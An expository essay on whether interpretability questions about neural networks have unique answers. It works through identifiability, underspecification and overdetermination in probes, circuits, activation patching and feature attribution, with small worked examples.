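# Do interpretability questions have unique answers? Identifiability, false discoveries and poor generalisation

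## Interpretability questions and what it means for them to have one answer

Interpretability is the branch of machine-learning research that studies how trained neural networks arrive at their outputs. Anyone who holds a network's weights can record every number it computes, but there are millions or billions of these numbers, so researchers look for shorter accounts that a person can follow. Identifiability concerns whether the evidence supports only one such account or several that contradict each other. Mechanistic interpretability is the part of the field that tries to recover the algorithms inside networks. In *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025) ask whether its criteria guarantee a unique explanation for a fixed behaviour.

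### Common questions and their methods

Much of the field's work takes up one of the following questions, each of which has its own family of methods.

- Which inputs mattered? Feature attribution methods, such as saliency maps, give each pixel or word a score for its contribution to an output.
- What does a layer encode? Researchers train a probe, a small classifier or regression, to read a property such as a word's part of speech from the layer's activations.
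- Which features does the model represent? A sparse autoencoder (SAE) rewrites activations as sums of a few directions from a large learned dictionary, and researchers then try to say what each direction stands for.
- Which components do the work? Researchers disable or overwrite parts of the network and watch the output. The usual product is a circuit, a subgraph of the network that supposedly produces the behaviour.
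- Which algorithm does the network run? In causal abstraction, researchers start from a candidate algorithm and look for activations that play the part of its variables.

### Networks as causal models

An activation is the value that a unit, or a whole layer, takes while the network processes an input. The computation graph has a node for each such value and an arrow from each node to the nodes that the network computes directly from it. Asiaee (2026), in *Certified Interventional Fidelity*, writes out a small case with two hidden layers:

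H₁ = f₁(X), H₂ = f₂(H₁), Y = f₃(H₂)

X is an input drawn at random from a chosen distribution, H₁ and H₂ are hidden activations, and Y is the output. These equations form a structural causal model, the standard object of causal inference, which consists of a set of variables, a function that computes each variable from its direct causes, and a probability distribution over whatever enters from outside. In a network, only the input enters from outside. The layers are the functions, and they are deterministic, so a given input always produces the same activations. The choice of input distribution, such as arithmetic prompts or factual questions, determines which behaviour is under study.

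An intervention replaces one of the equations and leaves the rest unchanged. Setting H₂ to a constant c, written do(H₂ = c), removes its dependence on H₁ and runs f₃ on c. Economists and epidemiologists can seldom intervene this way on the people they study, but an interpretability researcher can set any activation to any value, on any input, with one more run of the model.

Ablation replaces a component's activation with zero, its average, or a value from another input to remove the component's contribution. Activation patching copies an activation from one run into another. The researcher typically picks a clean prompt that produces the behaviour and a corrupted prompt that does not, runs the network on the corrupted prompt, and overwrites a chosen component's activation with its value from the clean run. Under the definitions in *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024), a patch can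 also target a single edge of the graph, so that only one downstream component receives the new value and the others still receive the old one.

An interchange intervention makes the same kind of swap in both a network and a candidate algorithm. The researcher writes down the algorithm and an alignment map, which assigns activations to the algorithm's variables. The researcher then swaps a variable's value between two inputs in the algorithm, makes the matching swap in the network, and checks whether the outputs agree. Interchange-intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of swaps for which the outputs agree. Geiger, Ibeling and colleagues (2023), in *Causal Abstraction*, use it to measure how closely an algorithm abstracts a network. They also define a distributed version for variables spread over many units, which translates the activations into another coordinate system, makes the swap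 there, and translates them back.

The researcher already knows the complete causal model, which is the network itself, but wants a much smaller object that stands in for it. Several smaller objects may do so equally well, so the answer can remain undetermined even with this much access.

### Identifiability in statistics

A statistical model is a family of probability distributions indexed by a parameter θ. It is identifiable when different parameter values give different distributions of the observable data, that is, when θ ≠ θ′ implies P_θ ≠ P_θ′. If two values give the same distribution, no amount of data can distinguish them.

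Suppose that measurements follow a normal distribution with variance 1 and mean a + b. The pairs (a, b) = (1, 4) and (2, 3) both give a mean of 5. After 10,000 measurements, the sample mean has a standard error of 0.01, so the analyst knows the sum to within about 0.02. But the analyst knows nothing about a alone, because every value of a fits equally well if b = 5 − a. The pairs that fit form a line, and more data locate the line more precisely without showing which point on it is correct. Identifying the point requires an assumption, such as b = 0, or another kind of evidence, such as a second instrument whose readings have mean a − b.

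The line is an equivalence class, a set of hypotheses that we cannot tell apart with the available evidence. Joshi, Mueller and colleagues (2026), in *Position: Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise*, give the example of two iron filings, only one of which is magnetised. Looking at them, weighing them and picking them up reveal no difference, but a magnet does. Which hypotheses belong to the same class therefore depends on which tests the investigator can run or has chosen to run. Joshi and colleagues also distinguish the estimand, the exact quantity a study is meant to find, from the estimator, the procedure that approximates it from data. In the line example, the data can determine the estimand a + b but not the estimand a.

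### The interpretability task

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (Méloux, Dirupo and colleagues, 2025), named after a brain-imaging study of a dead fish, applies this apparatus to neural networks. The paper dates from December 2025, and the website of ICML 2026, a machine-learning conference, lists it with a slightly different abstract. The definitions given here come from a substantially revised version from November 2026.

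An explanation takes the place of the parameter, and answers to queries take the place of the data. A query is any well-defined question about the network as a causal model. It may be observational (how often does this unit fire on these prompts?) or interventional (what would the output be with this unit at zero?). An interpretability task is a triple (μ, E, D):

- μ is a probability distribution over queries, which settles what the explanation must get right and how much each question counts;
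- E is the set of admissible explanations, for instance all linear classifiers or all subgraphs;
- D is a measure of the distance between two answers.

Each explanation e in E yields a predicted answer to every query, and the network itself yields the true one. The expected error of e is the average distance between the two over queries drawn from μ:

L(e) = E[D(true answer, answer of e)]

(The E before the square bracket denotes an expectation, not the set of explanations.) The best explanations are those with the smallest L(e), and together they form the equivalence class. The task is identifiable if this class has only one member. Méloux and colleagues do not count differences due to symmetries that the researcher has declared harmless in advance, such as a rotation of the coordinate system used for activations. If incompatible explanations still remain, they argue that a method should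 return the whole class and that returning one arbitrary member is misleading.

For a probe, μ contains only observational queries of the form "given the activations at a certain layer, what is the label?" E is the set of linear maps from activations to labels, and D is a classification loss. If D counts each mistake as 1 and each correct answer as 0, L(e) is one minus the probe's accuracy. Suppose two units in the layer always take the same value h. A probe with weights w₁ and w₂ on them computes w₁h + w₂h = (w₁ + w₂)h, so, as in the a + b example, the labels constrain the sum of the weights but not how it is divided between them. This doesn't matter to a researcher who only wants to predict the label, but it makes w₁ arbitrary as a measure of a unit's importance.

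For a circuit, E is the set of subgraphs. GPT-2 Small, a language model that researchers often use for this work, has 144 attention heads (the components that move information between words), so there are 2¹⁴⁴, or about 2 × 10⁴³, possible sets of heads alone. The queries in μ are interventional. For each candidate circuit, the researcher ablates everything outside it and looks at the output on prompts from the input distribution. D is usually the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when two probability distributions are identical and grows as they move apart. A small L(e) means that the circuit alone nearly reproduces the full network's output, a property called faithfulness, but other subgraphs might do so too.

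Interchange-intervention accuracy also fits the scheme. Méloux and colleagues point out that it equals 1 − L(e) when μ is uniform over interchange interventions, E contains the possible alignments between an algorithm and the network, and D counts wrong predictions. An ordinary benchmark fits too, and its answer is unique because a model's average score on a stated distribution of test items, under a stated metric, is one number.

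Identifiability is thus a property of a task and a system together. The same network may allow a unique answer under one choice of μ and E and many answers under another. A choice can be correct only relative to a purpose, but once a researcher has fixed all three elements, which explanation is best (or which ones tie for best) is a fact about the network. Someone could still choose the elements so that a favoured explanation comes out best. Méloux and colleagues concede this and ask only that researchers report their choice, so that readers can recognise a narrow E as an assumption. They also exempt exploratory work, which aims to generate hypotheses, and studies of what human users understand.

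### Four ways for an explanation to fail

The revised paper distinguishes non-identifiability from three problems easily confused with it: estimation error, misspecification, and a mismatch between the quantity measured and the claim made.

Estimation error comes from finite samples. A researcher draws a limited number of queries and answers each from a limited number of inputs, so repeating the procedure gives a somewhat different figure. In the numerical example, this error is the gap between the sample mean and 5. It shrinks at a known rate as the sample grows. For any score between 0 and 1, the bound that Asiaee uses guarantees an error of at most ε with probability 1 − δ once the number of independent tests reaches ln(2/δ)/(2ε²). If ε and δ are both 0.05, that is 738 tests, provided that the researcher sets the number in advance and does not stop early because the result looks favourable.

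Misspecification means that even the best explanation in E has a large expected error. Méloux and colleagues call this error the residual risk. For example, suppose a property holds when exactly one of two units is on, and all four on–off combinations are equally common. No linear classifier gets more than three of them right, so even the best one has an error of 25 per cent, however much data is available. Méloux and colleagues suggest that the dispute over whether networks represent concepts as linear directions could be framed in this way, by estimating the residual risk of the class of linear features and checking whether it is low.

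Non-identifiability means that several incompatible explanations achieve the same minimum error. It can occur alongside misspecification, as in the example just given, where four linear classifiers tie for best because each errs on a different one of the four combinations. It can also occur when the error is zero. A low error or a narrow confidence interval does not show that an explanation is unique, because both describe only how well that explanation does. For example, scoring a single circuit on a million prompts gives a near-exact estimate of its faithfulness but does not show how many other circuits match it.

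The remaining failure is a mismatch between what the analyst measures and what they claim. In the numerical example, the analyst estimates a + b correctly but reports it as a. In interpretability, the most common form is probably inferring that a network uses a property because a probe can read that property from a layer. The measurement may have none of the other defects, and the conclusion may even be true, but the experiment has not tested it.

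### Unique measurements and the claims built on them

Patching a single component shows how a measurement can have one answer while the claim drawn from it has many. Let g be a score for the behaviour, for example how strongly a language model prefers "Paris" to "Rome" as the next word. Asiaee defines the recovery that a patch achieves as

recovery = (g_patched − g_corrupted) / (g_clean − g_corrupted)

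and cuts the result off at 0 and 1. Suppose that g is +4 on a prompt about France, −4 on the same prompt about Italy, and 0 on the Italian prompt after the experimenter copies in one attention head's activation from the French run. The recovery is then 4/8, or one half. (The cut-off hides something: a patch that pushes the score below −4 counts the same as one with no effect.) Averaged over a stated distribution of prompts, the recovery is an ordinary estimand with exactly one value.

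The effect of an activation patch has a unique value only relative to several experimental choices. *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models* (Zhang and Nanda, 2023) found that different metrics and different ways of corrupting the prompt could lead to different interpretability results. According to *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024), the direction of the patch also matters. Copying clean activations into a corrupted run tests whether they are sufficient to restore the behaviour, while copying corrupted activations into a clean run tests whether the clean ones were necessary. A component with a backup elsewhere in the network can pass the sufficiency test and fail the necessity test. Such results can differ even though each patching effect has a unique value, because the experiments measure different quantities.

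A large effect from patching a component does not establish that the network stores or computes something there. Méloux and colleagues treat the effect as identifiable but the location as non-identifiable, because another pathway may suffice for the same behaviour and show an equally large effect. Two teams could patch different heads, both measure correctly, and publish incompatible accounts of where the mechanism is.

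Joshi and colleagues illustrate a similar gap with refusal, which is when a language model declines a harmful request. If activations at some layer predict refusal, a researcher can say that refusal is decodable from that layer. If overwriting them changes the refusal rate, the researcher can say that the intervention has that effect under the conditions tested. Neither result shows that the activations are *the* refusal mechanism, or that the effect will persist under a new kind of jailbreak (a prompt designed to get around refusals). A researcher may also ask which change to the activations would have made the model refuse a particular prompt that got past it. Because the network is deterministic, rerunning the prompt with a proposed change shows whether that change would have worked, but only for that run. Similarly, low reconstruction error in an SAE shows that its sparse dictionary describes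 the activations, but does not rule out a different dictionary that describes them equally well.

Closing the gap requires further assumptions. Lin and Liu (2026), in *Position: Mechanistic Interpretability Must Disclose Identification Assumptions for Causal Claims*, list three for activation patching: the targeted components account for all the causal pathways, the patch does not activate parallel circuits that were dormant before, and the behavioural metric reflects the property of interest. None of the ten well-known interpretability papers they reviewed had a section devoted to such assumptions. Five used a validation score, such as faithfulness, to support a causal claim without distinguishing the two, three did so with caveats, and two kept them separate. Lin and Liu picked the papers by hand and a single coder judged them, so the counts can't be used to estimate how common these practices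 are in the field. A follow-up with two coders and thirty papers also found no such sections, but the coders saw only titles, abstracts and publication details, which are weak evidence of what the main texts contain.

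## Why several explanations can fit the same computation

Several explanations can tie for the lowest error because of underspecification, where the observations do not constrain the explanations enough, or overdetermination, where the network has several pathways that each suffice for the behaviour. In *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability*, Méloux and colleagues associate underspecification mainly with predictive methods (probes, feature attribution and SAEs) and overdetermination mainly with causal ones (ablation, circuit discovery and interchange interventions). They recommend narrowing the set of admissible explanations to address underspecification, and using richer queries, usually more targeted interventions, to address overdetermination.

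### Underspecification

Take again the probe on two units that always agree, where only the sum of the weights matters. Suppose that it predicts the labels best when w₁ + w₂ = 1. The weights (1, 0), (0, 1), (0.5, 0.5) and (7, −6) then fit equally well. A researcher can break the tie by admitting only the best-fitting weights with the smallest sum of squares. Whenever w₁ + w₂ = 1,

w₁² + w₂² = ½ + ½(w₁ − w₂)²

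so the sum is smallest at (0.5, 0.5) and nowhere else. This is a form of regularisation, which is one way to restrict E, the set of admissible explanations.

However, the answer is unique only because of the rule. Another common rule, minimising the sum of absolute values, leaves (1, 0), (0, 1) and every point between them tied. The sum-of-squares rule would also return (0.5, 0.5) even if the rest of the network read only the first unit. Intervening on a unit would show which unit the network uses, but it would not help to choose between the probes, because the labels come from the researcher's dataset and the network does not recompute them when an activation changes.

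Philosophers of science call this problem contrastive underdetermination: the evidence for one theory supports other theories just as well. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Underdetermination of Scientific Theory* compares it to curve fitting, where infinitely many curves pass through any finite set of points. Each new point rules out infinitely many curves but leaves infinitely many others, so data alone never reduce the candidates to one. If only straight lines are allowed, two points are enough to do so.

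Underdetermination is transient if further evidence could end it and permanent if no possible evidence could. Bas van Fraassen's example of a permanent case is Newton's physics, which makes the same predictions whether the universe as a whole is at rest or moving at a constant velocity. Larry Laudan and Jarrett Leplin replied that theories that seem equivalent today may yield different predictions once scientists have new instruments or different background assumptions. Many cases in which several explanations fit a network equally well are transient in principle, since the researcher can always run another intervention. The exceptions are explanations that differ only by a harmless symmetry, such as a change of coordinate system, which no test could detect.

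### Overdetermination

In the standard example of overdetermination, from the philosophy of causation, two vandals throw rocks that shatter a window at the same instant, and either rock would have been enough. *Overdetermining Causes* (Schaffer, 2003) uses David Lewis's terms. Causes are redundant if each would have produced the effect without the others. Redundant causation is called preemption when only one of the causes actually produces the effect, for instance because one rock arrives first, and overdetermination when the causes are on a par.

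On a simple counterfactual test, one event caused another if the second would not have happened without the first. If two vandals break a window with throws that would each have been enough alone, neither throw passes the test, and only the two together count as a cause. Schaffer calls this view collectivism and argues against it. He holds that each throw is a cause, because knowing of either one is enough to predict and explain the breakage, and because a judge would hardly excuse one vandal on account of the other. Philosophers still disagree about when one effect can have many sufficient causes without this being a problem. *Overdetermination and causal connections* (2025) offers counterexamples to several widely accepted answers and argues that it depends on how the causes are connected.

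Ablating one component at a time applies the same counterfactual test to a network. *Missed Causes and Ambiguous Effects* (Mueller, 2024) describes two neurons that can each drive a third almost to its maximum. For example, suppose the third neuron's value is σ(−4 + 8a₁ + 8a₂), where σ is the logistic function, an S-shaped curve from 0 to 1, and a₁ and a₂ are each 0 or 1. The value is 0.018 with both neurons off, 0.982 with one on, and 0.99999 with both on. When both are on, ablating either one lowers the value by only 0.018, while ablating both lowers it by 0.98. A search that tests components one at a time and keeps only those with an effect above 0.05 would miss both neurons.

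Mueller thinks simultaneous redundant causes are rare in the everyday world, but that redundancy is very common in neural networks. Schaffer thinks simultaneous redundant causes are common everywhere. For example, when a large rock breaks a window, either half of the rock would have been enough, and it is no coincidence that the two halves arrive together. Neurons with strongly correlated activations may be similar. But Mueller also cautioned in 2024 that nobody had yet demonstrated simultaneous overdetermination in a large language model. Several causes of the same effect usually add up in these models, so each has a measurable effect of its own. The known cases, such as backup heads (attention heads that take over when another is ablated), were preemption. Chen, Yang and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models*, later reported groups of connections in GPT-2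 Small in which any one connection is enough. Méloux and colleagues also use "overdetermination" for backup pathways.

Restricting E, the set of allowed explanations, is a poor remedy for overdetermination. Suppose two vandals' rocks both hit a window, and either would have broken it. A rule that allowed only the first vandal's throw as an explanation would give a unique answer, but it would leave out a rock that really hit the window. Surplus pathways are also really there in the network, whereas surplus probes may not correspond to anything in it, and finding those pathways takes a further test.

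### A network with two sufficient pathways

Méloux and colleagues work through a minimal overdetermined network. The input X is 1 with probability p and 0 otherwise. Two internal nodes copy it, and the output is 1 if at least one of them is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A OR B

The network computes Y = X through two pathways, either of which would be enough. The candidate circuits are {}, {A}, {B} and {A, B}. To get a circuit's prediction, the researcher sets every node outside it to 0 and runs the network. When a query sets a node inside the circuit, the run uses that value, but setting a node outside doesn't change the prediction because the ablation has already fixed that node. The error on a query is the total variation distance between the predicted and true outputs, which here is the share of inputs on which the prediction is wrong.

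Suppose that μ contains only the observational query, Y given X. Circuit {A} outputs A OR 0, which equals X, so it is right on every input. So is {B}, and so is {A, B}, which ablates nothing. Only {} fails, because it always outputs 0, which is wrong when X = 1. Three of the four circuits have zero error, so the task is not identifiable. *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, an earlier paper by Méloux and colleagues, defines two explanations with the same goal and the same kind of simplification as incompatible if they describe different algorithms, or the same algorithm in different parts of the network. By this definition, {A} and {B} are also incompatible.

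Preferring the smallest circuit eliminates {A, B} but leaves {A} and {B}. Swapping the labels A and B turns one circuit into the other and leaves the network unchanged, so any criterion that treats the two nodes alike, whether size, sparsity or a prior probability, gives both circuits the same score. To choose between them, a researcher would need a rule that favours one label, such as alphabetical order. Some symmetric preferences do select a unique explanation. For example, a preference for the largest circuit treats A and B alike and selects {A, B}. The paper's proposition that no symmetric preference can do this is therefore too strong, but the argument holds for the two minimal circuits, which a search for small circuits would return.

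We now add four interventional queries, which set A to 0, A to 1, B to 0 and B to 1. With p = 1/2, the errors are as follows.

| Query | Network's output | {} | {A} | {B} | {A, B} |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No intervention | X | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| A set to 0 | X | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| A set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B set to 0 | X | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 | 0 |
| B set to 1 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
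| Average, equal weights | | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 |

With A set to 1, the network outputs 1 whatever the input. Circuit {B} leaves out A, so it still outputs X, which is wrong whenever X = 0. With A set to 0, the network still outputs X through B, but circuit {A} outputs 0. Only {A, B} matches the network on all five queries, so the task is now identifiable, although the network, the candidates and the error measure have not changed.

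A researcher could use fewer interventions. Setting A to 0 rules out {A}, and setting A to 1 rules out {B}, so there is no need to intervene on B. But setting A to 1 and, separately, B to 0 would not be enough, because {A} is correct on both queries. Setting A to 1 is also an interchange intervention, since it gives A the value it takes on an input with X = 1. For this reason, Méloux and colleagues expect interchange-intervention accuracy to distinguish between candidates better than ablation-based faithfulness.

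The interventions refute {A} only if we take it to include everything that matters for the behaviour. A does suffice for the behaviour, and so does B. The two circuits conflict only when someone treats evidence that one of them suffices as evidence that it is the whole mechanism.

### The value used for ablation

The three-way tie depends on setting outside nodes to 0. If the researcher sets them to 1 instead, {A} outputs A OR 1, which is always 1, and {B} and {} also always output 1. All three are wrong whenever X = 0, which is 1 − p of the inputs, or one half. {A, B} is then the only circuit with zero error, so the observational query alone identifies it. Giving an outside node its value from another randomly drawn input also breaks the tie. Circuit {A} then has an error of p(1 − p), or one quarter, because it is wrong when X = 0 and the other input is 1.

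The convention matters because one copy at 1 is enough to make Y = 1, but Y = 0 requires both copies to be 0. Setting the outside nodes to 0 changes only the runs in which Y should be 1, and the remaining copy still produces that output. Setting them to 1 changes the runs in which Y should be 0 and makes Y = 1 instead. Neither value is better in general. If the output were A AND B, {A} would fail with B set to 0 and succeed with B set to 1.

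Chen and colleagues describe the same asymmetry in activation patching. Noising, which copies corrupted activations into a clean run, recovers all of an AND gate but not all of an OR gate. Denoising, which copies clean activations into a corrupted run, does the reverse. A greedy search with noising tests nodes one at a time and permanently removes any that makes no difference. In the two-pathway network, with a clean input of 1 and a corrupted input of 0, the search might start with A. Noising A leaves Y at 1 because of B, so the search removes A. Noising B would then change Y, so the search keeps B and returns {B}. If it had started with B, it would have returned {A}.

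Chen and colleagues propose running both kinds of patching and combining the results. The circuits they found this way were about as faithful as those from noising alone, which they concede makes it hard to demonstrate an advantage. We would expect this from the two-pathway network, where {A} and {A, B} both have zero error on the observational query, so faithfulness can't distinguish between them.

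When researchers ablate part of a real network, they can replace its activations with averages, random noise or activations from many possible prompts. According to *Explanation Multiplicity* (2026), Miller and colleagues examined such choices and found that faithfulness scores were highly sensitive to seemingly insignificant changes, so a score reflects the researcher's methods as well as the circuit. Changing the ablation value changes what each circuit predicts, so it amounts to choosing a different set of explanations.

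### Monotonicity

The effect of the added interventions follows from a general result. An explanation is exact if its expected error is zero. Let Z(μ) be the set of exact explanations in E for the query distribution μ. Adding queries to μ can only shrink this set or leave it unchanged, and adding candidates to E can only enlarge it or leave it unchanged. As long as at least one exact explanation exists, the exact explanations are the best ones, so the equivalence class grows and shrinks in the same way.

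The proof is short for a finite list of queries, provided that D is zero only when two answers agree. The expected error of e is a weighted sum:

L(e) = Σ μ(q) · D(true answer to q, answer of e to q)

No term in L(e) is negative, so L(e) is zero only if e correctly answers every query with positive weight. Suppose μ′ gives positive weight to every query that μ does, and perhaps to others. An explanation that is exact under μ′ answers all of these queries correctly, so it is also exact under μ. Hence Z(μ′) ⊆ Z(μ). Because L(e) does not depend on what else E contains, adding candidates to E keeps every exact explanation exact and may introduce new ones.

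Therefore, if an exact explanation exists, dropping queries cannot make a task identifiable, and the queries' weights don't affect identifiability as long as they are all positive.

Both effects can reverse when no explanation is exact. Suppose that a researcher admits only {A} and {B}, to keep the circuits small, and again sets outside nodes to 0. If the queries are the observational one and A set to 1, {A} is exact and {B} is not, so the answer is unique. Adding the query that sets B to 1 gives {A} an error too, and with equal weights the two circuits tie at 1/6, so the answer is no longer unique. Enlarging E to include {A, B} restores uniqueness, because {A, B} is then the only best explanation. This limitation is serious in practice because, as Chen and colleagues note, smaller circuits tend to be less faithful, so the small circuits that researchers look for in language models will seldom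 be exact.

### Larger networks

Suppose the network has n copies of the input instead of two, and outputs 1 if any copy is 1. Every non-empty circuit answers the observational query correctly when the nodes outside it are set to 0. There are 2ⁿ − 1 such circuits, or 1,023 if n = 10. Setting single nodes to 0 rules out only the ten circuits that consist of one node, because any larger circuit still has a working copy. Setting a single node to 1 rules out every circuit that omits that node, so after one such query for each of the ten nodes, only the circuit containing all of them remains. Mueller similarly advises researchers to ablate active components and also to inject high activations into inactive ones.

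But both tests fail on some arrangements. Let four nodes copy X, and let the output be (A AND B) OR (C AND D). Setting any one node to 0 or to 1 leaves the output equal to X, so a search for components with individual effects finds none. The researcher has to change two nodes at once, for example by setting A and C to 0. The 144 attention heads of GPT-2 Small form 10,296 pairs and 487,344 triples. Mueller considers it intractable to test every combination of components, as do Chen and colleagues. With preemption, a researcher can at least ablate the components already found and see which others take over, but with simultaneous overdetermination the search finds no component to start from.

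The useful interventions were easy to choose in the two-pathway network because the wiring was known. In a large network, a pathway may be sufficient only in certain contexts, and nobody knows beforehand which interventions will separate it from the others. Méloux and colleagues call finding a set of interventions that separates the pathways the open problem.

Another limitation of the example is that the circuit {A, B} contains every internal node of the network, so the one explanation that the interventions identify is no simpler than the network itself. Méloux and colleagues suggest that causal abstraction could handle overdetermination by using a coarser description. Here, a single variable, "a copy of the input", might replace A and B. This description is compact and does not favour either pathway, but we can no longer use it to answer questions about A or B alone.

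## Which inputs mattered and what a layer encodes: attributions and probes

Most feature attribution methods and probes return one answer for a given network and fixed settings. That answer becomes ambiguous when a researcher uses it as evidence of what a decision depends on or how the network represents a concept, because networks or probes that agree on all the observed behaviour can give different answers.

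### Saliency maps and the softmax function

A saliency map is the gradient of one of a classifier's outputs with respect to its input. Each pixel's score is the rate at which the output changes as that pixel changes, so the researcher must first choose an output. An image classifier computes one number per class, the logit, and the softmax function converts the logits f₁(x), f₂(x), … into probabilities:

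p_i(x) = exp(f_i(x)) / Σ_j exp(f_j(x))

Many attribution methods use the gradient of the predicted class's logit with respect to the image. *Rethinking the Role of Gradient-Based Attribution Methods for Model Interpretability* (Srinivas and Fleuret, 2020) shows that the resulting map can be arbitrary. Adding any differentiable function g(x) of the image to every logit multiplies the numerator and denominator of the softmax by exp(g(x)), which cancels, so the class probabilities for each image stay the same. But the gradient of each logit changes from ∇f_i to ∇f_i + ∇g.

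The gradient of the log-probability does not have this problem. Taking logarithms and differentiating gives

∇ log p_i = ∇f_i − Σ_j p_j ∇f_j

Adding g to the logits adds ∇g to the first term and Σ_j p_j ∇g to the second. The probabilities sum to 1, so the second addition also equals ∇g and the two cancel.

For example, suppose an image has two pixels, x₁ and x₂, and a two-class network has logits f₁ = 2x₁ and f₂ = 0. The saliency map for class 1 is (2, 0). Adding g = 5x₂ to both logits gives 2x₁ + 5x₂ and 5x₂, and the map becomes (2, 5). The second pixel now has the higher score, although it affects neither probability. The gradient of log p₁ is (1 − p₁)(2, 0) in both networks.

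All of these maps are unique for fixed weights. The first logit changes with the second pixel at a rate of 0 in one network and 5 in the other, and both values are correct. But the two networks classify every image identically, so the logit map cannot support the claim that the second pixel matters to the classification. The researcher can remove the ambiguity by explaining the log-probability or the difference between two logits instead, because g cancels from both.

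*A Vulnerability of Attribution Methods Using Pre-Softmax Scores* (2023) tried this kind of manipulation on VGG19, an image classifier. In the altered network, heatmaps based on the logits highlighted the upper left corner whatever the class, while heatmaps based on the probabilities stayed the same.

Srinivas and Fleuret also asked why the logit gradients of ordinary networks often look like the objects in the images, when they could look like anything. With suitable normalisation, exp(f_i(x)) can serve as a model of the joint probability of image x and class i. Adding g changes the probability of the image but not the probability of the class given the image, so g is exactly the part of this model that classification does not determine. They conjectured that ordinary training happens to bring the model close to the real distribution of images.

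To test this, they trained versions of an 18-layer network on CIFAR-100, a set of small images in 100 classes, with extra loss terms that made the implicit model fit the images better or worse. They then removed the pixels that each network's gradients ranked as least important and measured how much accuracy fell. It fell least with rankings from the better-fitting networks. This was true even when they tested the unmodified network, for which those rankings worked better than the ones from its own gradients. This suggests that a realistic-looking map partly reflects what images of a class look like, not only how the network tells classes apart.

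In practice, explaining logits can work better than explaining log-probabilities. *A Backdoor-based Explainable AI Benchmark for High Fidelity Evaluation of Attributions* (2024) tested methods on networks with a planted trigger, so the relevant pixels were known. Gradient-based methods and methods that integrate gradients located those pixels better when they explained logits. One possible reason is the factor 1 − p₁ in the example above. If the network is 99.9 per cent confident, the gradient of log p₁ shrinks to (0.002, 0), and even slight noise can swamp it. Ordinary training also does not reward adding a misleading g. The softmax argument shows that such a g is compatible with the network's classifications, but not how large it is in a typical network.

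### Earlier failures of saliency maps and later explanations

Researchers had already found attributions that differed between equivalent networks. *The (Un)reliability of saliency methods* (2017) compared two networks for recognising handwritten digits that gave identical outputs, though one took pixels encoded from 0 to 1 and the other from −1 to 0. Plain gradients were the same for both networks, but some other methods gave different attributions. In a one-pixel version, the first network computes 2x and the second computes 2x′ + 2, where x′ = x − 1. For a white pixel, x is 1 and x′ is 0, and both networks output 2 with a gradient of 2. The gradient times the input, a popular score, is therefore 2 in the first network and 0 in the second.

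Integrated Gradients, which averages gradients along a path from a baseline image to the actual one, also gave different attributions for the two networks when the baseline was zero. Zero means black in one encoding and white in the other, so the attributions were measured against different images. The attributions agreed when both networks used a black baseline.

In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo and colleagues (2018) replaced trained weights with random ones and found that saliency maps could still look plausible. A map that barely depends on what the network has learned cannot explain what it has learned, even if it outlines the object well. In *Explanations Can Be Manipulated and Geometry Is to Blame*, Dombrowski and colleagues (2019) constructed images that changed the map almost arbitrarily while keeping the network's output the same.

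Méloux and colleagues treat this second result as a case of underspecification, which is correct if the queries concern only the output on the image itself. But a gradient measures how the output responds to small changes in the image, and that response does differ between the original image and the manipulated one.

Since then, researchers have traced much of this instability to a lack of smoothness. Srinivas and Fleuret add a rapid ripple, ε sin(mx), to a network's loss. With ε = 0.001 and m = 10,000, the loss changes by at most 0.001 but its derivative changes by up to 10. Explaining the log-probability therefore gives a unique map only if the probabilities match exactly on every input, and two networks whose probabilities match very closely may still have unrelated gradients. In *The Multiplicity Problem in Interpreting Model Internals*, Srinivas recommends training networks to be smooth,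 which limits such ripples and also tends to produce gradients that make more sense to people. Training this way changes the network, so it can't help explain an existing one.

### The impossibility theorem

Gradients describe only the effects of very small changes. Users often want to know about larger ones, for instance whether a higher income would make a model more likely to approve their loan. Many use Integrated Gradients or SHAP, which averages a feature's effect over many combinations of the other features. Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues prove in *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (2022; published in PNAS in 2024) that such methods can do no better than guessing at these questions.

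The theorem covers every method with two properties. A method is complete if its scores for an input x add up to the difference between the output on x and the average output on a baseline distribution:

Σ_j φ_j = f(x) − E[f(X)], with X drawn from the baseline

An attribution method is linear if, whenever the network is a sum of functions of single features, it gives each feature the score it would give if that feature's function were the whole network. SHAP and Integrated Gradients have both properties.

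The theorem also makes two assumptions. First, the feature varies continuously around its current value, and the baseline includes values outside the neighbourhood the user is asking about. This usually holds, because the baseline is typically a black image or the training data. Second, the class of possible models can combine the behaviour in question near x with simple piecewise linear behaviour elsewhere. Neural networks of moderate size satisfy this, but linear models do not.

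Now consider two hypotheses about the model near x, for example that the output rises with income and that it falls. The user sees the attribution and chooses between them. Specificity is the probability of keeping the first hypothesis when it is true, and sensitivity is the probability of rejecting it when the second is true, each for the least favourable model. Bilodeau and colleagues prove that, for any rule the user might follow,

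specificity + sensitivity ≤ 1

A coin toss already achieves 1.

Completeness is the main reason. Suppose that two models take a single feature x, whose value is 1 and whose baseline is 0. Model A outputs x. Model B rises by 1.5 per unit until x = 0.8, where it reaches 1.2, and then falls by 1 per unit. Both models output 0 at the baseline and 1 at x = 1, so any complete method gives the feature a score of 1 in both. But raising x to 1.1 increases A's output to 1.1 and lowers B's to 0.9. A feature can also score zero when small changes to it matter, since a model can have equal outputs at 0 and 1 and still be steep at 1. Bilodeau and colleagues point to a study of cancer trials that took near-zero Shapley values (the scores that SHAP approximates) to mean that an eligibility criterion had no effect on survival.

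The theorem concerns the worst case, and attributions might still work on a particular network, so Bilodeau and colleagues also studied average cases. For one simple family of curves with random coefficients, a complete and linear attribution differs in sign from the slope 25 to 50 per cent of the time. The researchers also trained ten networks on each of eight standard datasets. To find the correct answers, they varied one feature at a time by up to 10 per cent of its range and recorded the output. SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to chance in almost all the experiments. Plain gradients and other local methods sometimes did much better on tables of data, but every method was near chance on images. However, the image tests covered only single pixels, and users are more likely to care about whole regions.

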